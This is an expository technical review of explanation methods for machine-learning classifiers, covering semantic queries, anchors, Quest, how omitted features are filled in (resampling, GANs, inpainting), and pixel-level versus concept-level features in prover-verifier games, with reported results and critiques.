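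The "animal" query also depends heavily on the choice of photographs. The collection left out everything the classifier had assigned to the other 363 classes, so the query helps to separate two kinds of desert but is not sufficient for either. For example, a picture of a cat on a sofa contains an animal but is unlikely to be classified as a desert road.

Liartis and colleagues compared their method with other rule extractors on a table of mushrooms with 22 columns. With 100 described mushrooms, their rules agreed with the classifier on 92.7% of new cases, compared with 94.5% for RuleMatrix and 97.0% for Skope-rules. With 1,000 or more, agreement rose to 100%. However, their rules had about 14 conditions on average, while the other two methods' rules had about two or fewer.

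For handwritten digits, no descriptions existed, so a program described 250 images as sets of lines with a direction, length and position. The best correct rule for the digit 1 returned only two of the 30 images with that label. Other digits can also contain a long vertical line, and a query can't require that an image has no further lines. The restriction exists because descriptions may be incomplete. If breathlessness is missing from a patient's record, the patient may still have it.

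*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) asks models that handle both text and images to list the visible features of a picture, write if-then rules from labelled examples and pick the rule that fits best. This removes the need for a fixed vocabulary, but the procedure does not ensure that the chosen rule determined the class.

### When the vocabulary lacks the real reason

A semantic query can explain a classifier only if the vocabulary can express what the classifier responds to. Suppose the pet classifier responds to camera flash, and only images 1 and 2 were taken with a flash. The query "an animal and furniture" still scores 1 on all three measures because it matches all four outputs, even though it gives the wrong reason for them.

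A fifth photograph, of a cat on a sofa in daylight, would have the same description as image 1, but the classifier would label it "other". No query could then separate the two images. If the descriptions are accurate, such a pair proves that they omit something that affects the classifier's label. An insufficient query set in information pursuit fails in the same way. The absence of such pairs is only weak evidence that nothing relevant is missing, because hardly any two images have the same description in a detailed graph.

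More detail also makes coincidences more likely. The desert experiment had 1,155 concepts. If that many unrelated properties were each true of a random half of ten images, on average about one would match any given class exactly. Liartis and colleagues recognise this as a form of overfitting and say that computing a statistical measure of it would be far from trivial.

The journal *Semantic Web* rejected an earlier version of the paper, *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of queries*, and published the reviews. One reviewer, Rafael Peñaloza, called it "a huge leap of faith" to assume that the labels have anything to do with the features the classifier uses. In his example, every patient with a sore throat happens to have a short recording, and the classifier responds to the length, but the method would report "sore throat" as the reason. A second reviewer agreed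 that the labels could be completely unrelated to the classifier but still considered the framework a useful tool.

The published paper lists a similar example among its limitations and says there is no formal guarantee. It also mentions a proposal to call such results a "summary of predictions", which seems more accurate. The grey cube result is convincing mainly because the dataset's makers deliberately built that bias into it. The giraffe result is better treated as a hypothesis, to be tested by removing the animals from the photographs and running the classifier again.

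### Comparison with anchors

The search for an anchor includes that kind of check, because it alters the instance and tests whether the class changes. Otherwise the two explanations are closely related, since both are conjunctions of conditions and the formula for precision is the same if one draws z at random from the described items instead of from the altered copies.

Unlike the anchor software, which can generate as many copies as it needs, a query can only search a fixed collection of described items. The giraffe rule returned only 16 photographs. A rule with a true precision of 83% would have about a 5% chance of showing no exceptions in 16 random cases, and the search makes a lucky result more likely by choosing among many rules. But every photograph is real, and a query can use general terms and relations, such as "a vehicle on a road", that a list of superpixels cannot express.

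Anchors are also easier to apply to a new input, because someone has to describe a new photograph before a semantic query can be checked against it. A reviewer raised this point about the first submission, and Liartis and colleagues replied that they aimed to explain the classifier's general behaviour, not single predictions.

### Quest: a pair of queries for one prediction

The columns of a table already have names, so a query about them needs no separate vocabulary. Quest, the system that Geisler, Hättasch and Binnig (2022) present in *Demonstrating Quest*, explains a single prediction on a table with two database queries. The first describes why the classifier chose its class, and the second why it did not choose another. In their example, a classifier decides whether a wind turbine can operate safely:

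- Safe: 10 < wind speed < 50 and 15 < rainfall < 40.
- Not safe: 10 < wind speed < 100 and 15 < rainfall < 60, and either wind speed ≥ 50 or rainfall ≥ 40.

Together, the queries cover a neighbourhood with wind speeds from 10 to 100 and rainfall from 15 to 60. The explanation applies only within this neighbourhood, whereas LIME's weights come with no explicit boundary.

Quest finds the queries by training a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier near the instance. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) had used the same general idea. Quest has three templates for the surrogate:

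- A decision tree divides the neighbourhood into rectangles, as in the turbine example.
- A linear model draws a slanted boundary, such as "petal width ≥ petal height". It requires numerical columns that can be meaningfully compared.
- A distance-based model describes a round region of inputs similar to the instance.

For each candidate, Quest selects some of the columns and starts with a small neighbourhood around the instance. It trains the surrogate on the dataset rows inside that neighbourhood and calculates the share of rows on which the surrogate and the classifier agree. It then enlarges the neighbourhood until agreement falls below a threshold. The user can also limit the total number of conditions in the two queries. Among the surrogates that meet both the threshold and this limit, Quest chooses the one with the largest neighbourhood.

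Geisler and colleagues point out that an anchor can describe only a rectangular region and does not explain why the classifier rejected the other class. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 100. A linear surrogate can express this rule in one condition, while an anchor, which sets a separate interval for each feature, covers only part of the approved region.

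Quest's explanations depend on having enough rows near the instance. When data is sparse, the measured agreement may be based on only a few of them, although users can supply newly generated data for the evaluation. Agreement can also mislead when one class dominates, just as precision can for anchors. Quest displays the class balance next to the queries, which helps users notice this. The paper demonstrates the software but reports no measurements of its accuracy or usefulness, so it doesn't show that Quest's explanations are better than anchors in practice.

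Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, prove a general duality between rules and counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to the input that would change the class. The toy lender's applicant without a guarantor would be rejected after losing either the income or the low debts, so any rule that guarantees approval has to require both. Geng and colleagues use an existing counterfactual system to find rules. In their experiments, they report better rules than Anchor and another system, MinSetCover, at the same speed or faster.

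### Queries about the classifier itself

A query can also treat the classifier as its database. The language of *ExplAIner* has basic conditions that test whether every way of filling in the missing features gives a positive class, or whether every way gives a negative one, and it can compare sets by size. A user can therefore ask for the smallest exact reason. FOIL, the earlier language that *ExplAIner* builds on, cannot express this query, even for decision trees.

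ExplAIner covers only classifiers with yes-or-no features and two classes. If there is a fast way to check those basic conditions, as there is for decision trees, deciding any fixed query takes a fixed number of solver calls, however large the classifier is. Finding an explanation takes more calls than checking one, but the number grows only polynomially. These queries are evaluated on the classifier itself, so they avoid Peñaloza's objection, but their answers can only involve the classifier's input features.

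## What fills in the features left out of the explanation

An anchor and an exact reason both name a few features and treat the rest of the input as irrelevant. Whether the rest is irrelevant depends on which values it is allowed to take. The toy lender approves an applicant when (a and b) or c holds. For the applicant with a steady income (a = 1), low debts (b = 1) and no guarantor (c = 0), the rule "a = 1" had a precision of only 0.75 when the three features were unrelated.

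Now suppose that a and c agree for 92% of applicants, perhaps because people with a steady income find guarantors easily. Each feature is still true half the time, and b is still unrelated to the other two. Among applicants with a steady income, 92% have a guarantor, and the lender approves all of them. Half of the remaining 8% have low debts, so the lender approves those too. The precision of "a = 1" is now

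0.92 + (0.08 × 0.5) = 0.96.

This clears the usual threshold of 0.95, and the rule covers half of all applicants, twice as many as "a = 1 and b = 1". The anchor search would therefore return "steady income" as the whole explanation, although the classifier has not changed.

The new rule predicts decisions well for people with a steady income, but it explains this applicant's approval poorly. The applicant is one of the 8% without a guarantor, and the lender approves only half of that group, so the low debts were essential.

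### Six fillings for one rule

The figure of 0.96 is based on b and c taking values typical of people with a steady income. Filling them in other ways gives different results for the same population.

| What replaces b and c | What this assumes | Precision of "a = 1" |
|---|---|---|
| "No" for both | A blank is neutral | 0 |
| Every combination, counted equally | Any combination can occur | 0.75 |
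| A separate random draw for each | The features are unrelated | 0.75 |
| Both values from one random applicant | b and c may be related to each other, but not to a | 0.75 |
| A random value for each, but only half the time | Inputs close to the original matter most | 0.81 |
| Both values from an applicant with a steady income | The links in the data should stay intact | 0.96 |

The rule "a = 1 and b = 1" has a precision of 1 in every row. The best argument for exact reasons, despite their length, is that nobody has to choose a distribution, because a rule with no exceptions among all combinations of feature values has none under any distribution.

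The fourth row corresponds to how Ribeiro and colleagues fill in features for tabular data. The copied values are consistent with each other but can clash with the fixed ones. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* notes that the anchor software can generate records outside the distribution it was given.

The fifth row alters only some of the features outside the rule, as software for text and images commonly does. In the toy example, low debts then turn into high debts a quarter of the time, and the missing guarantor stays missing three quarters of the time. The lender rejects the applicant only if both happen, so the precision is 1 − (1/4 × 3/4) = 0.81. The features outside the rule still help keep the prediction the same, because much of the original remains in place.

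### Replacing words

The simplest filler for text is the "unknown" marker. Lopardo and colleagues warn that it can produce meaningless sentences that mislead a classifier. But for the word-counting classifiers they analysed, replacing a word with the marker has exactly the same effect as deleting it.

Whether repeated words are removed separately or together also matters. The anchor code decides separately for each occurrence, which is why adding a fifth "very" to the "very good" review dropped "very" from the explanation. LIME removes all occurrences of a selected word together. If the anchor code also removed them together, with a probability of 1/2, the rule "good" would have a precision of 0.5 however often "very" occurred, so "very" would stay in the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, describes the perturbation distributions of the two methods as closely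 related, so LIME faces many of the same choices.

A language model can instead supply words that suit the context. Seldon's documentation describes two ways to do this. The first fills all the gaps at once, so each new word suits the original sentence but not necessarily the other new words. For example, it could complete "She flew to" with "New Angeles". The second fills the gaps one at a time, with each choice taking the earlier ones into account, but this requires much more computation.

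In both versions, the new words depend on the words the rule keeps. Suppose a review complains of slow service and cold food, and the classifier reacts to "cold" but ignores "slow". If the rule keeps "slow", the language model will tend to fill the gaps with other complaints. This raises the rule's precision, so the ignored word can end up in the anchor. Lopardo and colleagues proved that their idealised search never selects an ignored word when a fixed marker fills the gaps. They report that their results also held in experiments where the language model BERT supplied the words, so the problem may be minor for simple classifiers.

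### Covering parts of a picture

Filling in is hardest for images, because there is no obvious way to complete a photograph with most of a dog missing. Seldon's *Anchor explanations for ImageNet* divides a photograph of a cat, which the network labels "tabby", into 15 superpixels. In each altered copy, it replaces half of the superpixels outside the rule with their own average colours. Superpixels tend to follow the outlines of objects, so a "removed" ear may remain as an ear-shaped patch in roughly the right colour.

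Ribeiro and colleagues instead cover everything outside the anchor with another picture. Their best-known example is a photograph that the Inception network labels "beagle", where the anchor is several parts of the dog. In some of the altered copies, these parts appear underwater, in the sky or on a human body, and the network still gives "beagle" a probability above 90%. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that legs and a plausible setting are less essential to the network than people would expect.

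They also call this distribution "quite unrealistic" and say that explanations based on it cannot be compared across images. But a more realistic distribution, limited to believable photographs, would not include a beagle's face on a human body, so it could not have revealed that the network classifies such an image as a beagle.

### Shapes that were not there and water that comes back

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, describe two opposite ways in which filling in can fail.

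Filling in pixels as if they were independent can create objects that weren't in the original picture. If an explanation method keeps a cat-shaped group of pixels from a completely black picture and fills the rest with random noise, the result looks like a black cat against a noisy background, and a classifier can detect a cat. A search for a small group of pixels with a high "cat" score can find such shapes. A realistic filling would prevent this, because a patch of plain black usually has more black around it.

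The second failure occurs when the generator has learned too well which things appear together in the data. Suppose a classifier recognises ships only by the water around them. The explanation keeps the ship, and a generator trained on the same photographs fills in the rest. Ships are always on water in those photographs, so the generator adds water. The classifier then predicts "ship", and the ship's own pixels appear to be sufficient. The same can happen with horses if many of the horse photographs carry a tag naming their source. The generator adds the tag, and a classifier that relies only on tags appears to recognise horses.

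The toy lender's precision of 0.96 arises the same way, because the filling gives most applicants with a steady income a guarantor. Pasted pictures largely avoid this problem, since few of them would contain water. The statement "pictures with a ship are labelled 'ship'" is still true of the photographs in the collection, but it misleads a reader who takes it to mean that the classifier recognises ships, or who applies it to a ship in dry dock.

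Explanations that rest on unrealistic inputs can also mislead by design, because a classifier can respond to such inputs quite differently from real data.

### How much the anchors change

*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* directly compares two ways of running the anchor software on tabular data, once with the training data and once with an even sample of all combinations of feature values. Both runs used up to 500 records from each of seven datasets and a threshold of 0.95. The reported precision is always counted over all combinations, even for anchors based on the training data.

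| Dataset | Conditions: training data | Conditions: even sample | Precision: training data | Precision: even sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 7.0 | 10.0 | 76.8% | 93.7% |
| Skin disease | 4.8 | 13.1 | 32.9% | 87.2% |
| Chess endgames | 7.9 | 3.6 | 69.4% | 97.3% |
| Letters | 13.2 | 13.7 | 71.3% | 66.3% |
| Soybean disease | 8.6 | 19.2 | 33.6% | 75.0% |
| Spam | 6.3 | 28.0 | 63.3% | 65.3% |
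| Textures | 16.5 | 17.5 | 32.2% | 31.6% |

Filling in the left-out features from the training data gave shorter rules on six of the seven datasets. This would be expected if features that usually occur together can stand in for one another, as income does for a guarantor in the toy example. The low precision of these rules is not necessarily a fault, because the count includes combinations missing from the training data. This explanation does not apply to the last column, where average precision reached 95% only for chess.

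The anchors search can also return different rules each time it runs on the same record. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) reports an average of about seven different rules per record in a dataset of reoffending scores. Averaging over hundreds of records smooths out much of this variation, but if one person's explanation changes after the distribution is changed, that is weak evidence that the distribution caused it.

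For images, *GANchors* (David, Keane and Noh, 2019) replaces the pasted pictures with ones generated by a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The program searches for a generated image that closely matches the superpixels in the rule, then places the original superpixels on top. David, Keane and Noh tested it on ten images of handwritten digits, one for each digit from 0 to 9, each divided into 15 segments.

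| Filling | Segments in the anchor | Precision | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted pictures | 4.2 | 0.982 | 5 seconds |
| GAN | 1.87 | 0.987 | 4.5 minutes |
| GAN with a trained starting point | 1.63 | 0.993 | 1.6 minutes |

The anchors became less than half as long, but the precision figures are not comparable because each was measured on a different kind of copy. David and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors may be shorter because the GAN produces less varied copies. If the kept segments contain a curve that occurs only in a 2, the GAN produces only 2s, so the classifier is tested on nothing else. The segments may therefore only be correlated with the pixels that matter. They still consider these explanations more faithful to the data, and point out that pasted pictures can also create accidental correlations.

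For a classifier that decides whether a person in a photograph is smiling, the anchors were the mouth, the lower face or both, which makes sense. However, a generator that has to match a smiling mouth may also draw smiling eyes, so the result does not establish whether the classifier uses the mouth or the eyes.

### The case for realistic inputs

Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, argue that a classifier's behaviour on improbable or impossible inputs matters little. Training gives reason to expect good predictions only on data like the training data. They also criticise the length of exact reasons.

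Wang and colleagues learn the distribution of the data and use it to fill in the missing features. Their model is a probabilistic circuit, which allows many probabilities to be calculated exactly. Precision can still be too hard to compute, so they instead maximise the expected prediction, the average probability that the classifier gives to the instance's class when the model fills in the missing features. Unlike precision, the expected prediction also distinguishes between a filled-in copy that barely keeps the instance's class and one that keeps it with 99% confidence.

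A high expected prediction guarantees a minimum precision. Let T be the probability at which the classifier assigns the class, and U the highest probability it can give while the kept features stay fixed. Copies that keep the class score at most U, and the others score less than T. Therefore,

expected prediction ≤ precision × U + (1 − precision) × T,

which rearranges to

precision ≥ (expected prediction − T) / (U − T).

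If T = 0.5, U = 1 and the expected prediction is 0.9, the precision is at least 0.8. Wang and colleagues report more accurate guarantees than anchors provide, and simpler explanations than logical methods.

These guarantees apply to the learned distribution, so they are only as good as the model. Wäldchen and colleagues say that no approach yet bounds the quality of such models, a problem that also affects the generative version of information pursuit. They say that modelling the distribution is complicated even for census records with 14 columns, and can lead to incorrect explanations.

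### Newer image generators

Image generators have improved greatly since the GAN experiments. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues that inpainting, which fills gaps with generated content, keeps pictures close to real data and explains classifiers better than crude masking. It cites medical studies that replace tumours or lesions with healthy tissue. Inpainting suits those cases because healthy tissue is the clear replacement, but there is no equally clear replacement for the background of a ship.

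*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to compare methods that highlight important pixels. It replaces the highlighted patches with content that fits the class the classifier ranked second, and checks whether the prediction moves towards that class. Aiming for a different class makes the generator less likely to restore the original object.

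This test replaces the important parts of the picture, whereas an anchor test keeps them and replaces the rest. The difference matters because the method replaces at most 50% of the picture. Beyond that, the generator often produces the second class by adding another object. The anchors in the GAN experiment kept fewer than two of 15 segments, leaving about 13 to fill. A better generator may not solve this, because a small part of a picture can fit many scenes.

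Another check is to repeat an experiment with a second generator. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) studies how people and vision-language models describe scenes after an inpainting model has removed an object. The paper notes that the generator fills the space with what it predicts belongs there and may also alter other parts of the picture. It therefore repeats the experiment on 1,306 scenes with a different type of generator, and the main difference between people and models remains. The same check would be useful for anchors, but it cannot detect a bias that both generators share; for example, two generators trained on similar photographs would probably both put water under the ship.

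### Training a classifier on partial inputs

Wäldchen and colleagues train a classifier to work with only part of the input, so they don't need to model the missing features. One program, Merlin, selects a few pixels that should reveal the correct class, and another, Morgana, selects pixels that should suggest a wrong one. The classifier, Arthur, outputs either a class or "Don't know!". Under some assumptions about how features are correlated, Arthur's success rates with Merlin and against Morgana (completeness and soundness) give a lower limit on how informative Merlin's features are.

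The image experiments still filled in the missing pixels, with either a fixed baseline or random values. Arthur, however, was trained on such images, so they were not out of distribution. Like information pursuit, this method replaces an existing classifier instead of explaining it.

### Tests that could decide between the fillings

Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. If a rule is meant to predict the classifier's output on ordinary inputs, the obvious test is to apply it to real inputs that the search did not use. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines a suitable score as the probability that the classifier gives the same class to a random input and to another input to which the first input's explanation applies. For anchors, this score is their average precision on real data.

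Ribeiro and colleagues measured how well anchors predicted the classifier's output on held-out records from three tables, with three classifiers for each. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%. Resampled rows were evidently realistic enough for these tables, despite the odd combinations of values they can contain.

The same test rarely works for photographs. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that a feature large enough to indicate the class will probably not appear twice in a complex dataset. Handwritten digits are an exception, and the researchers found 13 digit images that shared one feature of a 4.

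If a rule should instead identify what the classifier depends on, ordinary data may not be enough, because the ship and the water always appear together. A better test would start with a classifier that has a known fault, such as one trained to recognise ships by water alone. Researchers could compute anchors with each kind of filling and check which ones include the water. Pasted pictures should do well on this test, and a generator trained on the same photographs should do badly. David and colleagues used classifiers without a planted fault, so their shorter anchors do not show which filling better identifies what a classifier depends on.

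Photographs of ships in dry dock and of empty sea would be a further check because they are realistic but separate the two cues. For the toy lender, the equivalent check uses only applicants with a steady income and no guarantor. The rule "a = 1" predicts approval for all of them and is right half the time, while "a = 1 and b = 1" is right for everyone it covers.

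## Pixels, patches and superpixels compared with concepts

An anchor for a photograph of a ship can include the water only if the method has features that represent it. If the features are pixels, the water is made up of thousands of them. If they are superpixels, one region may contain both water and part of the hull. If they are named concepts, someone must have included "water" among them. Researchers disagree about which level is best. The choice affects how long the explanation is, how much computation the search takes and which faults in a classifier the explanation can reveal.

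### One reason at four levels

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "goldfinch" because the bird's belly is yellow. The photograph is 224 by 224 pixels, and the belly covers about 2,000 of them.

| Level | The same reason |
|---|---|
| Pixels | The pixel in row 131, column 97 has red 236, green 201 and blue 38, and so on for about 2,000 pixels |
| Patches | The 8×8 blocks at about 30 listed positions contain these particular colours |
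| Superpixels | Region 9 of this photograph is present |
| Concept | The belly is yellow |

Four questions bring out the differences between these levels.

| Level | Does it recur in other images? | Who decides that it is present? | How many candidates are there? | What can it miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Almost never | Nobody, since a computer compares numbers | 50,176 | Nothing, but some reasons need nearly every pixel |
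| 8×8 patches | Almost never in colour photographs | Nobody | 784, side by side | Patterns larger than a patch, unless the list is long |
| Superpixels | No, each belongs to one image | A segmentation algorithm, which draws the regions | About 15 in Seldon's cat photograph | Overall tone, and details smaller than a region |
| Concepts | Yes | A person or a trained detector | 312 in the bird collection | Anything without a name on the list |

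Low-level features need no labels. They are also what the classifier receives, so they don't depend on names that people might interpret differently. Two people can disagree about where a bird's belly ends or whether a dull bird counts as yellow, but not about whether a pixel has the value 236. Anything the classifier responds to must also be in the pixels, including things nobody thought to name, such as a camera flash or a sepia tone.

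However, an exact low-level reason hardly ever applies to a second image. An 8×8 colour patch has 192 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10⁴⁶² different patches. If the goldfinch sits ten pixels further to the left, a rule about fixed positions compares the wrong places. "The belly is yellow" remains true, and it is also true of other goldfinches, so a reader can test it on new photographs.

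Concepts make explanations shorter, but they don't always shorten the search for one. Fifteen superpixels give 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible rules, few enough to test them all if the classifier is fast. With 312 yes-or-no attributes, there are 2³¹² possible combinations, which is too many to test.

Some classifiers use features that fall between patches and concepts. According to Kolek and colleagues, a Prototypical Part Network learns typical visual parts from the training images, stores each one as a list of numbers and searches a new picture for the closest match. The match can be at any position, and nobody has to name the parts in advance. But Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that a learned part is not guaranteed to have the meaning the user needs.

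### How large a patch should be

In the 2022 experiments, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared their 3×3 patches with other widths on handwritten digits, each time stopping at 99% confidence.

| Patch width | Average number of patches | Pixels revealed | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 9.6 | 32.8 | 4.2% |
| 3 | 5.2 | 44.7 | 5.7% |
| 4 | 4.6 | 54.7 | 6.9% |

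Single pixels reveal the least of the image, but they produce long lists of scattered dots that mean little individually. Larger patches shorten the list but reveal more pixels, and each is more likely to contain several things at once. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose a width of 3 pixels because a patch of that size typically shows one edge or one piece of a stroke. Increasing the width to 4 shortens the list by only 0.6 patches on average and reveals ten more pixels.

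Their claim about what readers can interpret is a judgement, unlike the figures on length, which were measured. Patch width has little effect on how much computation the search takes, because an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 positions for a single pixel and 625 for a 4×4 patch. For one handwritten 6, patches of every width also covered roughly the same parts of the image.

Patches work well on these images partly because the digits are centred and about the same size, so a position means nearly the same thing in every picture. The pixels are also only black or white, so a 3×3 patch has just 2⁹ = 512 possible contents and the same answers recur. In two examples, a 0 and a 5, the first patch was black and the second, at the lower left, contained a white corner. In one of them, a third patch on the left then pointed to a 5.

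For clothing, the first patch is always at the top centre. If it is black, the item is probably not a top or a pair of trousers, because those fill the height of the image. If it is white, the item is not a shoe. This reasoning would fail if the photographer left a wide margin above the clothes.

### Patches against named attributes

Information pursuit, which selects the most informative query at each step, has used both patches and concepts as queries. The average number of queries ranged from 5.2 patches for digits to 14.5 for clothing, compared with 14.7 concepts (attributes) for birds. These figures cannot show whether patches or concepts are better because the tasks differ, with ten classes in each patch dataset and 200 in the bird dataset.

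One rough adjustment is to divide the initial uncertainty about the class by the number of questions. Ten equally common classes have an entropy of 3.3 bits, and 200 have 7.6 bits. If the answers removed all the uncertainty, each digit patch would contribute about 0.64 bits on average, each bird attribute 0.52, and each clothing patch 0.23. The gap between digits and clothing, which both use patches, is larger than the gap between digits and birds. By this measure, the difficulty of the task matters at least as much as whether the features are patches or attributes.

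Researchers have tested both patches and concepts on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, which allows a closer comparison. The 2023 version of information pursuit used 8×8 patches and classified 93.6% of images correctly after an average of 9.8 queries. Kolek and colleagues reached 95.1% with ten yes-or-no questions about concepts, but they had help from CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of captioned pictures.

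That help may explain the whole difference. In another experiment, Kolek and colleagues used a different version of CLIP, with scores instead of yes-or-no answers. Accuracy was 88.6%, even with 128 questions, whereas the usual version reached 96.9% with ten scores. Replacing the model that answers the questions therefore changed accuracy by about eight points, compared with a difference of 1.5 points between patches and concepts.

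Unlike concept explanations, patch explanations also leave readers to supply the concepts themselves. In one CIFAR-10 example from Chattopadhyay and colleagues, the first patch showed part of an animal's snout, and the model leaned towards "cat". After a later patch showed the left ear, the model was over 99% confident that the animal was a dog. The researchers supplied the words "snout" and "ear", while the method returned only squares of colour. Readers may therefore see something other than what the classifier responded to.

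### Superpixels depend on the segmentation algorithm

Superpixels need no labels and are large enough to recognise, but the algorithm that draws them does not use the classifier. Quickshift, a common choice, groups pixels that are close together and similar in colour. It might outline the goldfinch's belly neatly, split it where a shadow falls, or join it to a yellow leaf behind the bird.

The choice of segmentation algorithm changes the anchor even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose the altered copies keep each region with probability 1/2. If the belly is one region, the anchor has one condition and coverage 0.5. If a shadow splits the belly in two and the classifier needs both halves, the anchor has two conditions and coverage 0.25. If the belly and the leaf form one region, no rule can show which mattered.

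Liu, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *Beyond Attribution*, replace these fragments with whole objects. Their framework, UnCLE, applies to several existing methods, including anchors and LIME, and leaves the core algorithm of each as it is. It makes two changes:

1. A pretrained model finds concepts in the input. For photographs, this is SAM, a segmentation model that outlines objects. For text, a language model lists topics.
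2. A generative model produces the altered copies. It receives instructions about which concepts to keep and which to remove, and then redraws the picture or rewrites the text.

The anchor search then runs as usual, with conditions such as "the sentence has this concept" instead of "this word occurs". The table shows the average share of altered inputs that the rules covered.

| Classifier and task | Ordinary anchors | Concept anchors |
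|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, film reviews | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, fake news | 3.4% | 22.8% |
| BERT, film reviews | 3.9% | 24.5% |
| BERT, fake news | 4.1% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, questions about pictures | 10.5% | 21.8% |

Coverage rose by an average of 11.2 percentage points and precision by 13.0 across all the experiments, which also included three image classifiers on three datasets each. For the questions about pictures, precision rose from 75.4% to 93.1%. Liu and colleagues measured both kinds of anchor on copies altered at the level of words and superpixels, which should favour the ordinary anchors. The ordinary anchors' 75.4% is therefore puzzling, because a search with the usual threshold of 0.95 should not return rules with such low precision on its own kind of copies. Many of the ordinary searches may have failed to reach their threshold.

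These results do not isolate the effect of concepts, because the generative model changes the filling as well as the features. For photographs, SAM also outlines objects without naming them. A condition about one of these objects is still a condition about a region of one picture, so part of the gain may come from better-drawn superpixels. Testing SAM's regions with the old filling, and Quickshift's regions with the new one, would separate the effect of the regions from that of the filling.

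Liu and colleagues checked whether the generator followed instructions. An object detector confirmed that the requested objects were present or absent in 98.1% of the altered photographs, and the corresponding figures for text ranged from 94.7% to 98.1%. These checks do not show that the generator left everything else unchanged. For the film reviews and news, the language model GPT-4o both extracted the concepts and judged whether the new texts contained them.

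Liu and colleagues also report better results for LIME. They deleted the most important features and measured how far the classifier's confidence in its original answer fell. Averaged over all the percentages of features deleted, the drop was 0.164 larger with concepts. However, they deleted a given percentage of features rather than of pixels. Deleting an object that is larger than a superpixel removes more of the picture, so confidence would tend to fall further even if the features were ranked no better.

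### The prover-verifier game with concepts

Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, play the game that Wäldchen and colleagues devised for Merlin, Morgana and Arthur, but with concepts instead of pixels. A pretrained extractor first converts the picture into a list of concept values, and it stays unchanged during training. Merlin and Morgana each choose a fixed number of entries from the list, and Arthur predicts the class from those entries alone or declines to answer. Two rates measure success:

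completeness = P( Arthur gives the correct class from Merlin's concepts )

soundness = P( Arthur gives the correct class or declines, given Morgana's concepts )

Training alternates between the players. Merlin adjusts his choices to lower Arthur's error, and Morgana adjusts hers to raise it. Arthur then minimises

(1 − γ) × (error with Merlin) + γ × (error with Morgana),

where γ sets how much weight he gives to resisting Morgana. After training, only Merlin chooses.

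Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a private code. For instance, Merlin might select "sofa" for every cat, and Arthur would learn to answer "cat" whenever he received "sofa", regardless of what it showed about the picture. Morgana discourages this because she can select "sofa" for a dog, which would lead Arthur to misclassify it as a cat.

Turan and colleagues compared the game at both levels, and also tested ordinary networks on pixels or concepts without the game. The figures are percentages of correct answers, which for the game means completeness. The two CLEVR-Hans datasets contain computer-generated shapes, and these runs used versions without the planted bias. COCOLogic contains photographs classified by logical combinations of the objects in them.

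| Dataset | Ordinary network, pixels | Ordinary network, concepts | Game, pixels | Game, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 98.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 | 79.3 | 15.3 | 83.3 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 69.0 | 35.1 | 67.0 |
| COCOLogic | 65.8 | 70.1 | 42.6 | 75.4 |

For photographs, the game works far better with concepts than with pixels. The pixels contain the necessary information, since the ordinary pixel network was more accurate than the ordinary concept network on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But training three networks together fails when two of them must pick out small sets of pixels.

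Turan and colleagues' own results do not fit well with their explanation that this failure comes from the large number of pixels. The pixel version did worst on CIFAR-100, whose images have only 1,024 pixels, and did very well on the 16,384-pixel images of CLEVR-Hans. The variety of the photographs and the number of classes may matter more. The two versions also started from different pretrained networks, and the concept version again relied on CLIP for all three photograph datasets.

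Soundness was at least 96% everywhere, including for the pixel version on CIFAR-100. But soundness is informative only when completeness is also high, because an Arthur that always declined would have 100% soundness. The result is therefore weak evidence for the pixel version.

For the shapes, Merlin selected 12 concepts per picture, and an example explanation recovered the actual rule for the class: a small cube and a small metal sphere. For photographs, Merlin selected 32 concepts per picture. Turan and colleagues illustrate "coffee mug" with the five concepts that Merlin chose most often across 32 pictures. These five give a readable summary of the class, but the full evidence for any one prediction is 32 concepts.

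Concepts do not by themselves prevent a classifier from using a bias. For example, the bias in CLEVR-Hans3 involves grey cubes, and "grey" is itself a valid concept. Trained only on biased pictures, the concept game was right on 99.4% of biased pictures and 94.2% of unbiased ones. An ordinary network that received the same concepts was right on slightly more of the unbiased pictures, 95.0%. The game helped once it had a few counterexamples to learn from. When Turan and colleagues added 105 unbiased pictures to the training and validation data, the game reached 97.1%, while the ordinary network stayed at 94.8%.

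### Whether concepts recur depends on how they are measured

Completeness and soundness set a lower limit on the precision of Merlin's features with respect to the true class. This limit depends on assumptions about correlations between features and about Morgana's strength. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that one generally cannot verify these assumptions from data.

Measuring the precision directly would avoid these assumptions, but it requires other pictures with the same selected values. Such pictures exist for the shapes because their values are discrete. CLIP's values are scores with many decimal places, so two photographs almost never share even one exactly, let alone 32. Turan and colleagues therefore treat the theory as motivation for their method, not as something their experiments measured.

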